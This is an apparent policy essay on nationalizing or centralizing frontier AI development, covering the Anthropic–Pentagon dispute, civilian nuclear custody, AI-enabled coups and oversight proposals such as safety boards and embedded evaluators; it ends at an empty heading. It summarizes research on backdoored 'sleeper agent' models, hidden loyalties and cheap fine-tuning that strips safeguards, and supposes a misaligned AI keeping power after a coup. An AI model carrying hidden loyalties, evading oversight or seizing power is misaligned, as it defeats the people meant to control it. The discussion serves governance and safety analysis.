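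Some lab employees disagreed with their companies' approach. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their competitor, and so did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that the Commerce Department used its export controls to issue the order that led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, shortly after Fable 5's launch. Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement about the order, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees and gave no details of the security concern.

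Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards on cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. The company considered the problem narrow, according to Greenberg Traurig, and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reported that customers regained access on July 1.

The June suspension is a poor example of militarization, because the Commerce Department wanted fewer people to have access to Anthropic's models, whereas the Pentagon had wanted the company to permit more uses of them in February. A safety advocate who thought the safeguards were inadequate might have welcomed the suspension. But the episode does show how little the government has to explain when it interrupts a private lab's business. Officials hadn't published the evidence, so outsiders couldn't judge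 whether the danger justified switching off the models.

### What the dispute says about state control

Opponents of a national project can point out that the government that would run it employs the officials who demanded Claude without limits. If Anthropic's engineers had worked for Hegseth, he could have ordered them to remove the restrictions, and the public might never have heard about it. As a private company, Anthropic could refuse, publish its reasons and sue, and the lawsuit made Michael's memo and the negotiators' emails public.

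Supporters of state control can reply that the refusal achieved little. The Pentagon had another supplier within hours. Anthropic's limits still apply to its own models, but they don't restrict how the military uses other companies' models.

Refusals by individual companies are weak protection if the military needs only one frontier lab to agree to a dangerous use. If each of four labs has an independent 50% chance of refusing, the chance that all four refuse is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Even if each had an 80% chance of refusing, it would be only 41%. A merged project would be better protection if it had a 50% chance of refusing, but its leaders would probably be less likely to refuse than those of a private company, since they would be turning down the people who had appointed them and could dismiss them.

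These numbers are invented, and the labs' decisions wouldn't be independent. Anthropic's punishment gives the other three a reason to agree. If Anthropic had won easily in both courts, its example might have encouraged them to refuse.

The dispute is therefore better evidence against Pentagon control of a national project than against state control in general. It involved one company and one department under one administration. A project run by a civilian agency, with limits Congress wrote into law, could turn out differently.

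### When civilians kept the bombs

The United States has tried something like state control of AI labs before. In 1946 Congress chose a civilian Atomic Energy Commission to take over the Manhattan Project, after scientists campaigned against a bill that would have given the military a larger role. From January 1947 the commission owned the country's atomic bombs and the factories that made them. The Air Force had the planes, but it couldn't take the bombs unless the president ordered the commission to hand them over.

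In July 1948, with the Soviet Union blockading West Berlin, Defence Secretary James Forrestal pressed President Truman to give the military custody of the atomic bombs. Truman refused, saying he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. In this case, state control limited military use even during a crisis.

Civilian custody of nuclear weapons didn't last. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman gave the Air Force the nuclear cores for nine bombs. President Eisenhower transferred many more weapons because the military argued that it might not have time to collect them after a surprise attack. By the late 1960s the armed forces held nearly all the finished weapons.

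Civilian custody also never stopped military needs from shaping the commission's work. In 1949 its scientific advisers, led by Robert Oppenheimer, and three of its five commissioners opposed a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, but Truman ordered the work to go ahead. The American stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 31,000 in 1967, and a civilian agency made nearly all of them. Civilian custody limited the military's access to the weapons for a few years, but it did much less to keep the laboratories on peaceful work.

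As the military gained custody of American nuclear weapons, presidents relied more on technical controls. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons stationed with NATO allies, so that nobody could use them without a code from higher authority.

A civilian agency could in one respect control an AI model better than the commission controlled its bombs, because soldiers can use a model that runs in someone else's data centre, whereas a bomber crew has to carry the bomb. The agency could hold the weights, check what the military asked the model to do, and cut off forbidden uses. In a war, though, the military would want copies on its own ships and bases, where an enemy couldn't cut the connection, and it would have the same good argument about time that it had in the 1950s. The agency would then need the equivalent of Kennedy's locks, and nobody has publicly shown a lock for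 model weights that would hold against the people who control the computers.

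## Would one state-backed project concentrate too much power?

Even if a civilian agency kept the military out of a national AI project, the agency could end up with more power than any government has ever had. In *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (December 2024, updated March 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar treat this risk as the main reason to leave the labs separate. They call the paper a rough research note, and its conclusion is much more tentative than the arguments it prompted.

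### How a merger concentrates power

A merger would give the new project its competitors' chips and researchers, and remove the outsiders best able to catch it misbehaving. Suppose a lab trains its model to give advice that quietly favours the lab's own political interests. An engineer at a competing lab has the skill to notice, and her employer would gain from publicizing it. After a merger, she would be accusing her own employer. Customers would also have nowhere else to go, so the project would be under less pressure to build AI that served them.

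People outside the project would probably get worse AI too. Companies that compete for customers have to sell good models quickly and cheaply, whereas a monopoly can keep its best model for itself. Davidson and Hadshar are thinking of future systems that could greatly increase what a person can do. A newspaper checking government accounts, or a city suing a federal agency, might have to use AI far weaker than the government's.

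Critics of a single project expect any AGI project to work closely with the government. They argue that the president could be deeply involved in one project, but not in five labs at once. That project would then gain the state's money, intelligence and legal powers, and the project and the government would be less able to check each other.

How much a merger would concentrate power depends on what would happen without one. If one private lab were about to leave the others far behind, power would become concentrated anyway. A merged project could also operate under rules that made it share its models. But someone could change those rules, and the project would then have little reason to keep serving its customers, because it would not risk losing them to competitors as a company in a competitive market does.

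### A tentative verdict

Davidson and Hadshar think "it's very unclear whether centralizing would be good or bad". Their best guess is that it is "probably net bad" because of the risks from concentrated power, though they are very uncertain about this too. They are more confident that nobody should feel very sure centralizing would be good.

Their guess depends partly on expecting a merger to achieve little. They think China would respond by working faster and trying harder to steal the weights, so America wouldn't gain much of a lead or much more room to be careful. They also think the government could protect several labs well enough. They say they could be wrong if China lacks the chips to speed up, if American regulators fail to slow the race among private labs, or if somebody designs a single project that really does limit its own leaders. They also accept that a higher estimate of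 the risk of losing control could reverse their conclusion.

They think how well an arrangement is run matters more than how many projects it has. But they admit that a good version of either a single project or several needs a competent government. Officials too careless to regulate five labs would probably also run one lab badly, so it is unfair to compare a well-designed national project with badly regulated companies.

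Critics of a single state-backed project also don't accept that the industry will shrink to one project on its own. Rising costs will reduce the number of labs, but perhaps not to one. If it cost $100 billion to develop AGI and the market for it was worth $300 billion, two labs could split the market and both make money. The critics worry more about a lab that automates its own research and gets so far ahead that nobody can catch up. That would remove the benefits of having several labs even if the government never merged them.

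### How AI could help a small group seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how concentrated power could end in dictatorship. People who seize power have always needed soldiers to occupy buildings, civil servants to carry out orders, and workers to keep the economy running. Any of them can refuse or warn someone. Spying on a population also takes an enormous staff. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 employees and 189,000 informants for a country of 16 million people.

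A plot is easier to hide when it needs fewer people. Suppose each person who has to know about it has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. Exposure is almost certain with 1,000 people, but the chance falls to about 18% (1 − 0.99²⁰) with 20.

A leader could concentrate power openly by replacing staff with AI systems that obey only him, presenting each replacement as a way to save money. He wouldn't have to automate the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the armed forces stayed out.

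Someone could also give AI systems a hidden loyalty. A model would seem to serve everybody as it spread through government offices and weapons, but would secretly favour one person when it mattered. If it helped train later models, it could pass the loyalty on.

Experiments suggest that this is a serious possibility, though none has shown a model helping anyone take over a country. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues described models trained to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model as a customer might, failed.

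Marks's result weakens the argument that competing labs would expose hidden loyalties in one another's models, because a lab can't normally inspect a competitor's weights. Competitors can supply expertise, but someone else may have to make the lab give them access to its files. A government could do that without merging the labs.

The remaining danger is that a few people might have exclusive access to AI that was better than any human at hacking, planning and weapons research, while everyone else had something much weaker. They could then overpower the government without first placing their AI inside it.

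| Danger | If one project replaces several | If the state replaces private owners |
|---|---|---|
| AI replaces people who could refuse | One supplier's systems may run every agency | The president already commands the soldiers and officials the AI would replace |
| Hidden loyalties | Fewer independent experts to find them, but also fewer places to plant them | Inspectors may get more access, but officials can classify what they find |
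| Exclusive access | No competitor is close behind | Leaders can combine the AI with police, spies and weapons |

A chief executive who wanted to seize power would probably benefit most from hidden loyalties in his AI models, because he would need those models inside a military he didn't command. A president would have less need to hide anything. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar advise governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless other risks make it necessary.

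Some safety advocates think human coups are a minor danger compared with losing control of AI. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a coup could lead to that loss of control. People seizing power with AI would have to trust it with a great deal and couldn't easily bring in others to supervise it. A misaligned system might wait for the plotters to put it in charge and then keep the power for itself.

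### Is a president safer than a chief executive?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who predicted a national project, agrees that superintelligence would give its owners frightening power. In Situational Awareness he calls his case for the state "Burkean", after Edmund Burke, the 18th-century politician who preferred long-tested institutions to new ones. He argues that America's courts and constitution have survived for centuries, while lab boards have barely been tested. He asks readers to imagine Elon Musk with final command of the nuclear arsenal. He also hopes that allies such as Britain and Japan would join the project and help restrain it.

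American law partly supports his view. The Bill of Rights limits the government but mostly does not apply to companies. If a federal agency denied people access to its AI because of their political opinions, they could sue under the First Amendment, but they would usually have no such claim against a private lab. Voters can also remove a president, but only a company's directors or owners can remove its chief executive.

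But a state can already arrest people, tax them and send an army, while a company would have to acquire those powers. Companies have occasionally done so. The East India Company had more than 200,000 soldiers in the early 19th century and ruled much of India for profit. Parliament gradually tightened its control over the company and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, but Indians still couldn't vote out their rulers.

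Some of the institutions that would have to oversee a secret AI project are also much younger than the Constitution, and recent experience with them is discouraging. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed three members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had reported on the NSA's collection of phone records, and left the board without a quorum. President Trump also dismissed about 17 inspectors general. In September a federal judge ruled that these dismissals were unlawful but didn't reinstate the inspectors.

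The company-run alternative isn't reassuring either. The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people aren't free if they live at someone else's mercy, even when that person treats them kindly. On this view, a lab with no competitors and a president with no opposition are both objectionable, however generously they use their AI.

### The left-wing case for public ownership

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, shares Davidson and Hadshar's fear of concentrated power but draws the opposite conclusion. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (October 30, 2026), he argues that a handful of tech executives already have that power and that the public should take it from them. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and recalls that OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman for being "not consistently candid". He is appalled that Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance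 of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and still helps to build it. Outsiders can't tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors, and Ackerman thinks nobody should have to rely on these companies' word.

Ackerman also attacks a draft bill that Anthropic supports. The bill would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He calls this permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because a threshold for blocking a release doesn't make smaller disasters legal. But he reasonably objects that a company is helping to write the rules for its own products.

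Many readers of Ackerman's column thought he wanted the government to bail out the AI companies. France had paid owners heavily when it nationalized industries in the 1980s, and some assumed he was proposing the same. When he reposted the column on his own site three days later, he explained in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) that the owners should get nothing, and suggested using the Defense Production Act to take the companies. But the Act no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution would still require compensation.

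A harder question for Ackerman is who would run the labs after nationalization. He dislikes how closely AI companies work with the security services, and had already raised that concern about the labs' Pentagon contracts in *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy*, published in Forever Wars. Nationalization would put the same technology under the government that signed those contracts. The owners would lose their power, but ordinary people would gain some only if they could direct the officials who took over.

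Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) attacks a more detailed proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders. The largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% in shares to a public investment fund. The government would get votes, seats on their boards and the power to block decisions it thought would hurt citizens. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) favours going further. The labs would remain separate under Sanders's plan, but they might not stay independent of one another for long if one shareholder held half the votes in all of them.

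Opponents of government ownership have different politics. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned against nationalization while Trump himself was considering public stakes (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*). Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, said Trump's ownership plan would make George Orwell blush (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump's AI ownership plan would make George Orwell*). The libertarian objection in *Reason* is that politicians of both parties now want shares and vetoes, as with the government's stake of roughly 10% in Intel. The magazine also notes that Facebook's dominance looked permanent until teenagers lost interest. Customers might leave a leading AI lab too, but that would matter less if its AI could already improve itself.

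Small government stakes in the labs raise a different problem, because a government that makes money from the labs has less reason to restrain them. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, suggests that governments could hold stakes without votes, which would share the profits and leave control where it was. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, argue that executives who offer shares expect to get more back in favourable policy.

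Two months later, the same writers supported nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if the markets reject them (Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*). They noted that the founders of both labs had feared what companies would do with AI, but then gave in to the same commercial pressures. They think a public owner could build models around democratic values instead. The companies would also be much cheaper to buy after the markets had rejected them.

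Other people on the left would rather spread the technology around. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, a think tank, told Mother Jones (*What AI regulation and ownership could be*, 2026) that the public needs free tools it can adapt and build on more than it needs a share of the big companies' revenue. Such tools would directly address unequal access, but offering the most dangerous models this way would be harder, since a lab can't publish weights and also keep them from thieves.

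### If the alternative is China

Hawks can accept all these dangers and still prefer an American project. A Chinese government with superintelligence would face no independent courts, free press or opposition party, and it might extend its power far beyond China. Harris and Harris concede that traditional checks "weren't designed for this", but they believe the race has already begun.

This is a good reason to care who wins, but it supports a merger only if merging makes an American victory more likely, which Davidson and Hadshar doubt. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) adds that the United States can beat China at building better AI but not at centralizing power, because an authoritarian government loses nothing at home by doing so.

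The AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group, argues in *Early US policy priorities for AGI* that an American race for superintelligence concentrates power because leaders can claim that strategy requires them to keep the best models to themselves. But the group thinks a race with no government oversight would be even worse, since at least one lab would probably rush into building an AI that takes over. It therefore prefers state involvement to none, but this does not amount to support for a single secret project.

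Someone can also want America to stay ahead and still distrust its leaders. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher wants the United States to remain the dominant superpower, but he warns that Americans may never be free again if it automates the military and the executive branch without strengthening the checks on them. He thinks the country should plan on the assumption that it will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

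### Courts, Congress and soldiers who say no

South Korea's president tested the kind of checks that Aschenbrenner relies on. Late on December 3, 2024, Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. A special forces commander later testified that Yoon had told him to break in and drag the lawmakers out. The soldiers mostly avoided using force, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted unanimously to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April. It credited the quick vote partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

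Parliament and the court played their constitutional roles, but they could do so only because the soldiers were reluctant to obey Yoon. Machines that obeyed him might have cleared the chamber before the vote.

Human soldiers don't always refuse, and one soldier's refusal may or may not spread to others. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders obeyed.

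American courts depend on other people to enforce their rulings. The marshals who carry out their orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president. When the Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills, he gave them back. If a future president ignored such a ruling, judges would have to hope that officials, bankers and engineers obeyed the court instead. Each job the government automated with AI would leave fewer people able to do so.

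Congress can stop funding a state-backed project. The Constitution doesn't let it fund an army for more than two years at a time, so an army loses its legal funding if Congress does nothing. Congress would lose much of this control over an AI project if the project earned its own money or if private investors paid for it, as Harris and Harris propose. Their plan would spare taxpayers but weaken one of the few checks that don't require anyone to disobey the president.

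These checks wouldn't all fail at once. AI can take over office work well before robots can patrol a city, so for years a president might be able to do without analysts and lawyers but still need soldiers, police and power station workers. But he could use AI surveillance during those years to find out which of them were likely to refuse orders.

An AI model that reliably refused unlawful orders might be safer than a frightened young soldier, and its copies would behave the same way in every unit, but whoever controls the weights can retrain it. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed many of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. Labs have had time to improve their defences since then, but those defences mostly guard against tampering by customers rather than by the model's owners.

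Aschenbrenner's argument is therefore strongest for the present, when a president can't do much without many other people. It gets weaker as AI takes over their work, and the project Aschenbrenner proposes is meant to build AI that could take over nearly all of it. A private lab would be easier to restrain at that stage, provided the state still had soldiers and officials who didn't depend on the lab's models.

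### Findings that would change minds

The gap between the leading labs is probably the most important thing to watch, because several labs can check one another only if they stay fairly close. If one moved a year ahead and its lead kept growing, Davidson and Hadshar's case against a merger would be much weaker, because the choice would then be between a private monopoly and a public one.

It would also help to know how often competitors expose one another's misconduct. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. That is encouraging, but they did it by agreement, and neither was trying to uncover a secret the other wanted to hide. If labs stayed quiet for fear of retaliation, keeping them separate would protect the public less than Davidson and Hadshar hope.

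More experiments like Marks's could show what auditors need to find a hidden loyalty. Researchers could train stronger models to be secretly loyal to a particular person and vary what the auditors are allowed to see. If auditors kept failing without access to the weights, a legal right to inspect the weights would matter more than the number of labs. If they failed even with that access, nobody should put such models in charge of weapons, whoever owns the lab.

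Supporters of a national project could make their case much stronger by showing that the project's director couldn't abuse it. They could give a skilled team the director's full powers and ask it to make a model serve the director's personal interests without the overseers noticing. Repeated failures would be good evidence that the project's checks worked, while a quick success would be a reason not to start the project.

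Any agency that uses AI could also count each year how many people would have to cooperate for it to commit a serious abuse, such as spying on the president's opponents. Nobody knows how low that number can safely go. But if it fell from several thousand to a dozen, the agency would have lost one of its main protections against abuse, even if no law had changed.

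## Ways to add state security while keeping outside checks

The government can guard a file of model weights without hiding the results of tests on the model, and several proposals rely on this. It could protect a few private labs and otherwise leave them alone. It could let labs keep their weights and methods secret but require them to publish what their models can do and what has gone wrong. Or it could set up a national project and write outside checks into the law that creates it.

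### Protecting a handful of private labs

Under government protection, labs would have to meet security standards and their security staff would need clearances, but the labs would keep their owners and research plans and continue to compete with each other. Government hackers would try to break in to test the defences. Researchers wouldn't need clearances unless they worked on a classified contract, so they could still publish test results and invite outsiders to examine a model.

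Rose Hadshar expected the government to be able to bring two to five labs up to SL4 or perhaps SL5, but she didn't show how she reached that range. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (which makes the Grok models) all train large models, so protecting five labs could cover most of the American frontier. If the government could protect only two, officials would have to pick them and decide what the others may build. Hadshar suggested that labs might need a licence to go beyond a certain level of risk. The government could then refuse a licence to any lab that couldn't guard what it wanted to train.

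One modest step in this direction is the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which members of Congress from both parties introduced in June 2025. Its sponsors included the two leaders of the House committee on competition with China. The bill would have the NSA's AI Security Center write a "playbook" for defending advanced AI against theft, covering weak points at data centres and labs, the information that would help a thief most, and ways to detect and stop attacks. The NSA would also have to describe a hypothetical project to build AI in a highly secure government facility, so the bill involves some planning for a national project, though it wouldn't require labs to do anything.

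The bill has not become law as a separate act, and if Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Congress used the annual defence act of December 2025 to make the Pentagon write security requirements for the AI it buys, but those apply to a lab only through its defence contracts.

Work on the technical standard is further along. The SL5 standard, published in May 2026, gives labs and inspectors a common text, but following it is voluntary. Making it compulsory could take a long time. The Pentagon published the first version of its cybersecurity certification scheme for contractors in January 2020 and only began putting it into contracts in November 2025. Even sharing warnings depends on a temporary law. A 2015 act protects companies that share details of attacks with one another and the government, and CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday,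 discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November that the act would expire in December.

However, labs with better security can still race each other just as hard, and each still decides for itself when a test result is alarming enough to stop.

Security help could also give the government a new way to pressure a lab. Officials who cut Anthropic out of Pentagon contracts in a dispute over military use could also threaten to end its threat briefings. Congress could reduce this danger by having an agency that doesn't buy AI for weapons provide the help, and by entitling every lab that meets the standard to the same help.

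### Secret weights and public test results

In his article for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo proposes disclosures that would leave the weights secret. Companies could promise them and governments could require them:

- Once its models reach agreed scores on certain tests, a lab keeps a public table of its best results, including those of models it uses only internally.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers can query every model the lab is still using internally, under heavy monitoring, to look for flaws and study alignment.
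- The lab publishes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its work isn't endangering people, keeps it up to date and takes public comments.
- Employees can criticize the safety case online without showing the company their posts first.

Kokotajlo says he is less confident in these measures than in his general argument against secrecy. He also recommends transparency proposals he wrote with Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House.

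Some people who want to extend America's lead over China also support more disclosure. Fist, Khan and colleagues summarized the August 2026 proposals of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They are especially concerned about labs using AI to automate AI research, which could speed up progress with little warning. They want labs to disclose how AI progress works in general, how well AI can do particular research tasks, how far each company has automated its own research, how it manages the risks, and what principles it trains its models to follow.

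They think most of this information should be public, but that the law should require only some of it. They want Congress to legislate on risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the written principles for models. They want companies and industry bodies to share the more scientific information voluntarily, as they once did. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published a detailed account of GPT-3's design and training.

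Deciding which information is too valuable to publish is difficult. Suppose a lab argues in its safety case that staff can trust a model's written reasoning because the lab avoided a certain training technique. Outsiders need that detail to check the argument, but competitors could also learn something about the lab's methods from it. Fist and colleagues argue that most frontier labs in both countries probably already know the general technical measurements, so publishing them would change little. They would make an exception for breakthroughs that foreign companies lack. A lab that decided alone what counts as a breakthrough would be tempted to include too much. Reviewers who had read the full safety case could at least certify that the public version wasn't misleading.

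The Frontier Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, includes some of these reporting duties. It would require developers to publish how they review risks before using a model internally. They would also have to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI took at least ten days to tell Australia about its agent's access to Medicare files. If that incident counted as critical, a 72-hour rule might have informed American officials sooner, though not necessarily the public.

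Kokotajlo's plan to let 10,000 researchers query internal models would create a security problem. A lab's internal models may be well ahead of those it sells, so their answers would be especially useful to a company trying to copy their abilities through distillation. Monitoring and limits on use would help, but with that many accounts the lab should assume a few belong to spies or careless people. Kokotajlo accepts that openness would let some bad actors learn things sooner, though he thinks people exaggerate the harm.

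He also concedes that the same small group would still make the important decisions. Publishing a worrying result may embarrass a lab into stopping, and employees, customers or Congress may step in. But if the lab carries on, the disclosure rules would not force it to stop.

### A national project that needs permission to continue

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a merged project answer to a civilian board of technical experts, which would be the most powerful of her safety features. The project would need the board's approval before the main training run, before any further training, before staff used the model for their own work, and whenever it wanted to give the model access to new systems, data or computing power. Each time, the technical teams would present a safety case, and a supermajority of the board would have to accept it.

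She models the appointments on those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. It has up to five members, all nuclear safety experts nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. That board can only make recommendations, whereas hers could refuse. Aschenbrenner has also suggested that the Senate confirm a project's key officials.

Suppose the AI board had the same five seats and party limit, and needed four votes to approve a step. At least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree, and any two members could block it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let the president halt a training run on his own authority, but under the four-vote rule he couldn't start one alone.

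Requiring the board's approval would also change what happens when a president dismisses its members. When the federal privacy board lost its quorum in 2025, the agencies it watched kept working. An AI project that lost its board would have to stop, if the law counted votes against all five seats, including empty ones. The president would then want to fill the seats quickly with people who agreed with him, and a friendly Senate might confirm them. In June 2025, Trump dismissed a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another body Hastings-Woodhouse uses as a model.

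Anyone on a technical team, however junior, could also halt a training run by telling one designated colleague, who would stay away from the model so that it couldn't persuade them to ignore the request. Within about an hour, the person who raised the alarm would explain it to the project's audit and risk teams. A longer pause would need more senior approval, and the board would make the final decision. Toyota gives workers similar authority to stop a production line. A spy on the project could abuse this power to cause delays, so Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a weaker version in which staff request a pause and reviewers must answer quickly.

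She wants urgent warnings to reach the president as fast as news of a military crisis. In 1959 the government set up CRITIC, a system for sending critical intelligence to top officials. In its first year, it cut the average time for a message to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. For less urgent disagreements, she recommends a panel from outside the employee's chain of command, with a representative to speak for anyone who wants to stay anonymous.

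Other officials would oversee the managers. A special inspector general with AI expertise could look for flaws in the project's safety work, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe before each major step. If the project were a defence contract, the Pentagon's inspector general could examine it too. The Pentagon has to send that office's findings to Congress twice a year and publish them within 60 days, with the secret parts removed.

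Congress would also need its own staff with clearances so that legislators could discuss what they learned with experts, which Senator Rockefeller could not do in 2003. From 1946 to 1977, Congress had a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy with specialist staff, and the law required the Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". The committee was well informed, but it also became an enthusiastic promoter of nuclear power. Legislators who oversee a secret programme for years may likewise come to want it to succeed.

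Finding independent alignment reviewers would be hard because there are few of them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests looking for board members and auditors at METR and Redwood Research, among others. If the project recruited most of these people and bound them to secrecy, hardly anyone with their expertise would be left to criticize it from outside.

Her safety features still leave most of the danger from concentrated power. She says this problem is outside the scope of her paper, and wants the board to judge only whether a model is technically safe, as far as that can be separated from the question of who holds power. So a perfectly obedient AI could pass every test and then help the president spy on his opponents. She does recommend planning for an attempted coup from inside the project, but that plan would be of little use if the plotters were the people responsible for carrying it out.

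Hawks would instead object to the delay. Reactor designers have to show that a large core meltdown is likely less than once in 10,000 years. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a much more advanced AI, and Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that her rules would delay AGI until researchers make breakthroughs that might take years. If Congress had funded the project to beat China, it might remove the board's veto the first time a veto made the project lose its lead.

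### Who could see what

The proposals don't cover everything, so some entries in this table give the most natural reading of a plan rather than a rule it states.

| | Protected private labs | Public reporting | National project with a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | A small number of lab staff | A small number of lab staff; outside researchers can query the model but not copy it | Cleared project staff and the board |
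| Algorithms | Lab staff who need them | Lab staff; the public gets general findings | Cleared project staff, the board and auditors |
| Test results | Lab staff, inspectors and anyone the lab chooses | Everyone, with a few details left out | Project leaders, the board, auditors and cleared congressional staff |
| Incidents | The lab and its victims; officials if the law requires a report | Officials within days, then the public | The president, the board and Congress; the public gets an edited report |
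| Military uses | The lab and the Pentagon, as far as the contract allows | No clear public right to know | Project leaders and cleared congressional staff |

Military use is the hardest for outsiders to check under any of these plans. Even a lab that runs its own model for the Pentagon couldn't discuss secret uses freely. The government could still publish totals. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence already reports each year the number of foreign targets under one large surveillance programme, without naming them. It could also report how often agencies used AI to analyse data about Americans, or how many times they asked a lab to lift a restriction.

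### Outside evaluators inside OpenAI

None of these plans is fully in place as of December 2026, but the labs have started to let a few outsiders in. In September, Anthropic promised to give independent evaluators inside the company the same access as employees, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators want this. Outsiders have often tested only the finished model, shortly before release, when it may already have been working inside the company for months. The attack on Hugging Face arose much earlier in development than such tests would have covered. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every copy of a model in use.

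On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with four organizations. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining human control, whether models try to undermine it in tests or during internal use, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts.

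Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported that METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed, and can choose what to investigate. METR will also check whether OpenAI's systems can recognize such behaviour. Transluce will examine OpenAI's safety tests and plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses the results when deciding whether to release a model. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Goodfire will also publish its findings.

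OpenAI keeps a lot of control over Apollo's work. Apollo can examine only the models, periods and questions the two agreed on, and can talk only to employees whom OpenAI selects. OpenAI may withhold information for security, commercial or technical reasons. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of organizations but argued that these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

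Apollo can publicly explain which questions it couldn't assess and how missing evidence affects its conclusions, a right that would be worth copying in a classified project. A cleared reviewer with the same right could tell the public that the project had refused to show her its activity logs, without revealing their contents. People would then have a better idea of how much to trust her approval.

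### An accord with deadlines but no penalties

Six companies signed the White House accord on September 29. They promised to set up internal controls to monitor what their AI can do and teams to run them, work with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). These commitments focus more on model behaviour and oversight than on theft. They are voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering giving them legal force.

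The accord gained a timetable when officials met its signatories on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each company is to have an internal team and an outside auditor to monitor model safety, and to announce how it will introduce controls that keep models from unexpectedly getting into other systems. Minimum standards for these controls should follow by January 31, 2027, and the companies aim to have their independent board committees meet by then.

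A company could meet all of these deadlines with a weak auditor. It chooses and pays the auditor, and none of the four commitments, as iDNES.cz describes them, requires it to publish the findings. A good auditor could still find a serious problem and report it to a director who would otherwise never have heard of it.

Illinois has put auditing into law, which is firmer than a voluntary promise. But a state law can't authorize auditors to see classified federal information, and a state would have great difficulty enforcing it against a national project. ITPro reported that California sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. States can sue a private lab much more easily than they can sue a federal agency, so a national project would probably weaken this outside check even if no one intended it to.

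### The Super Intelligence Force

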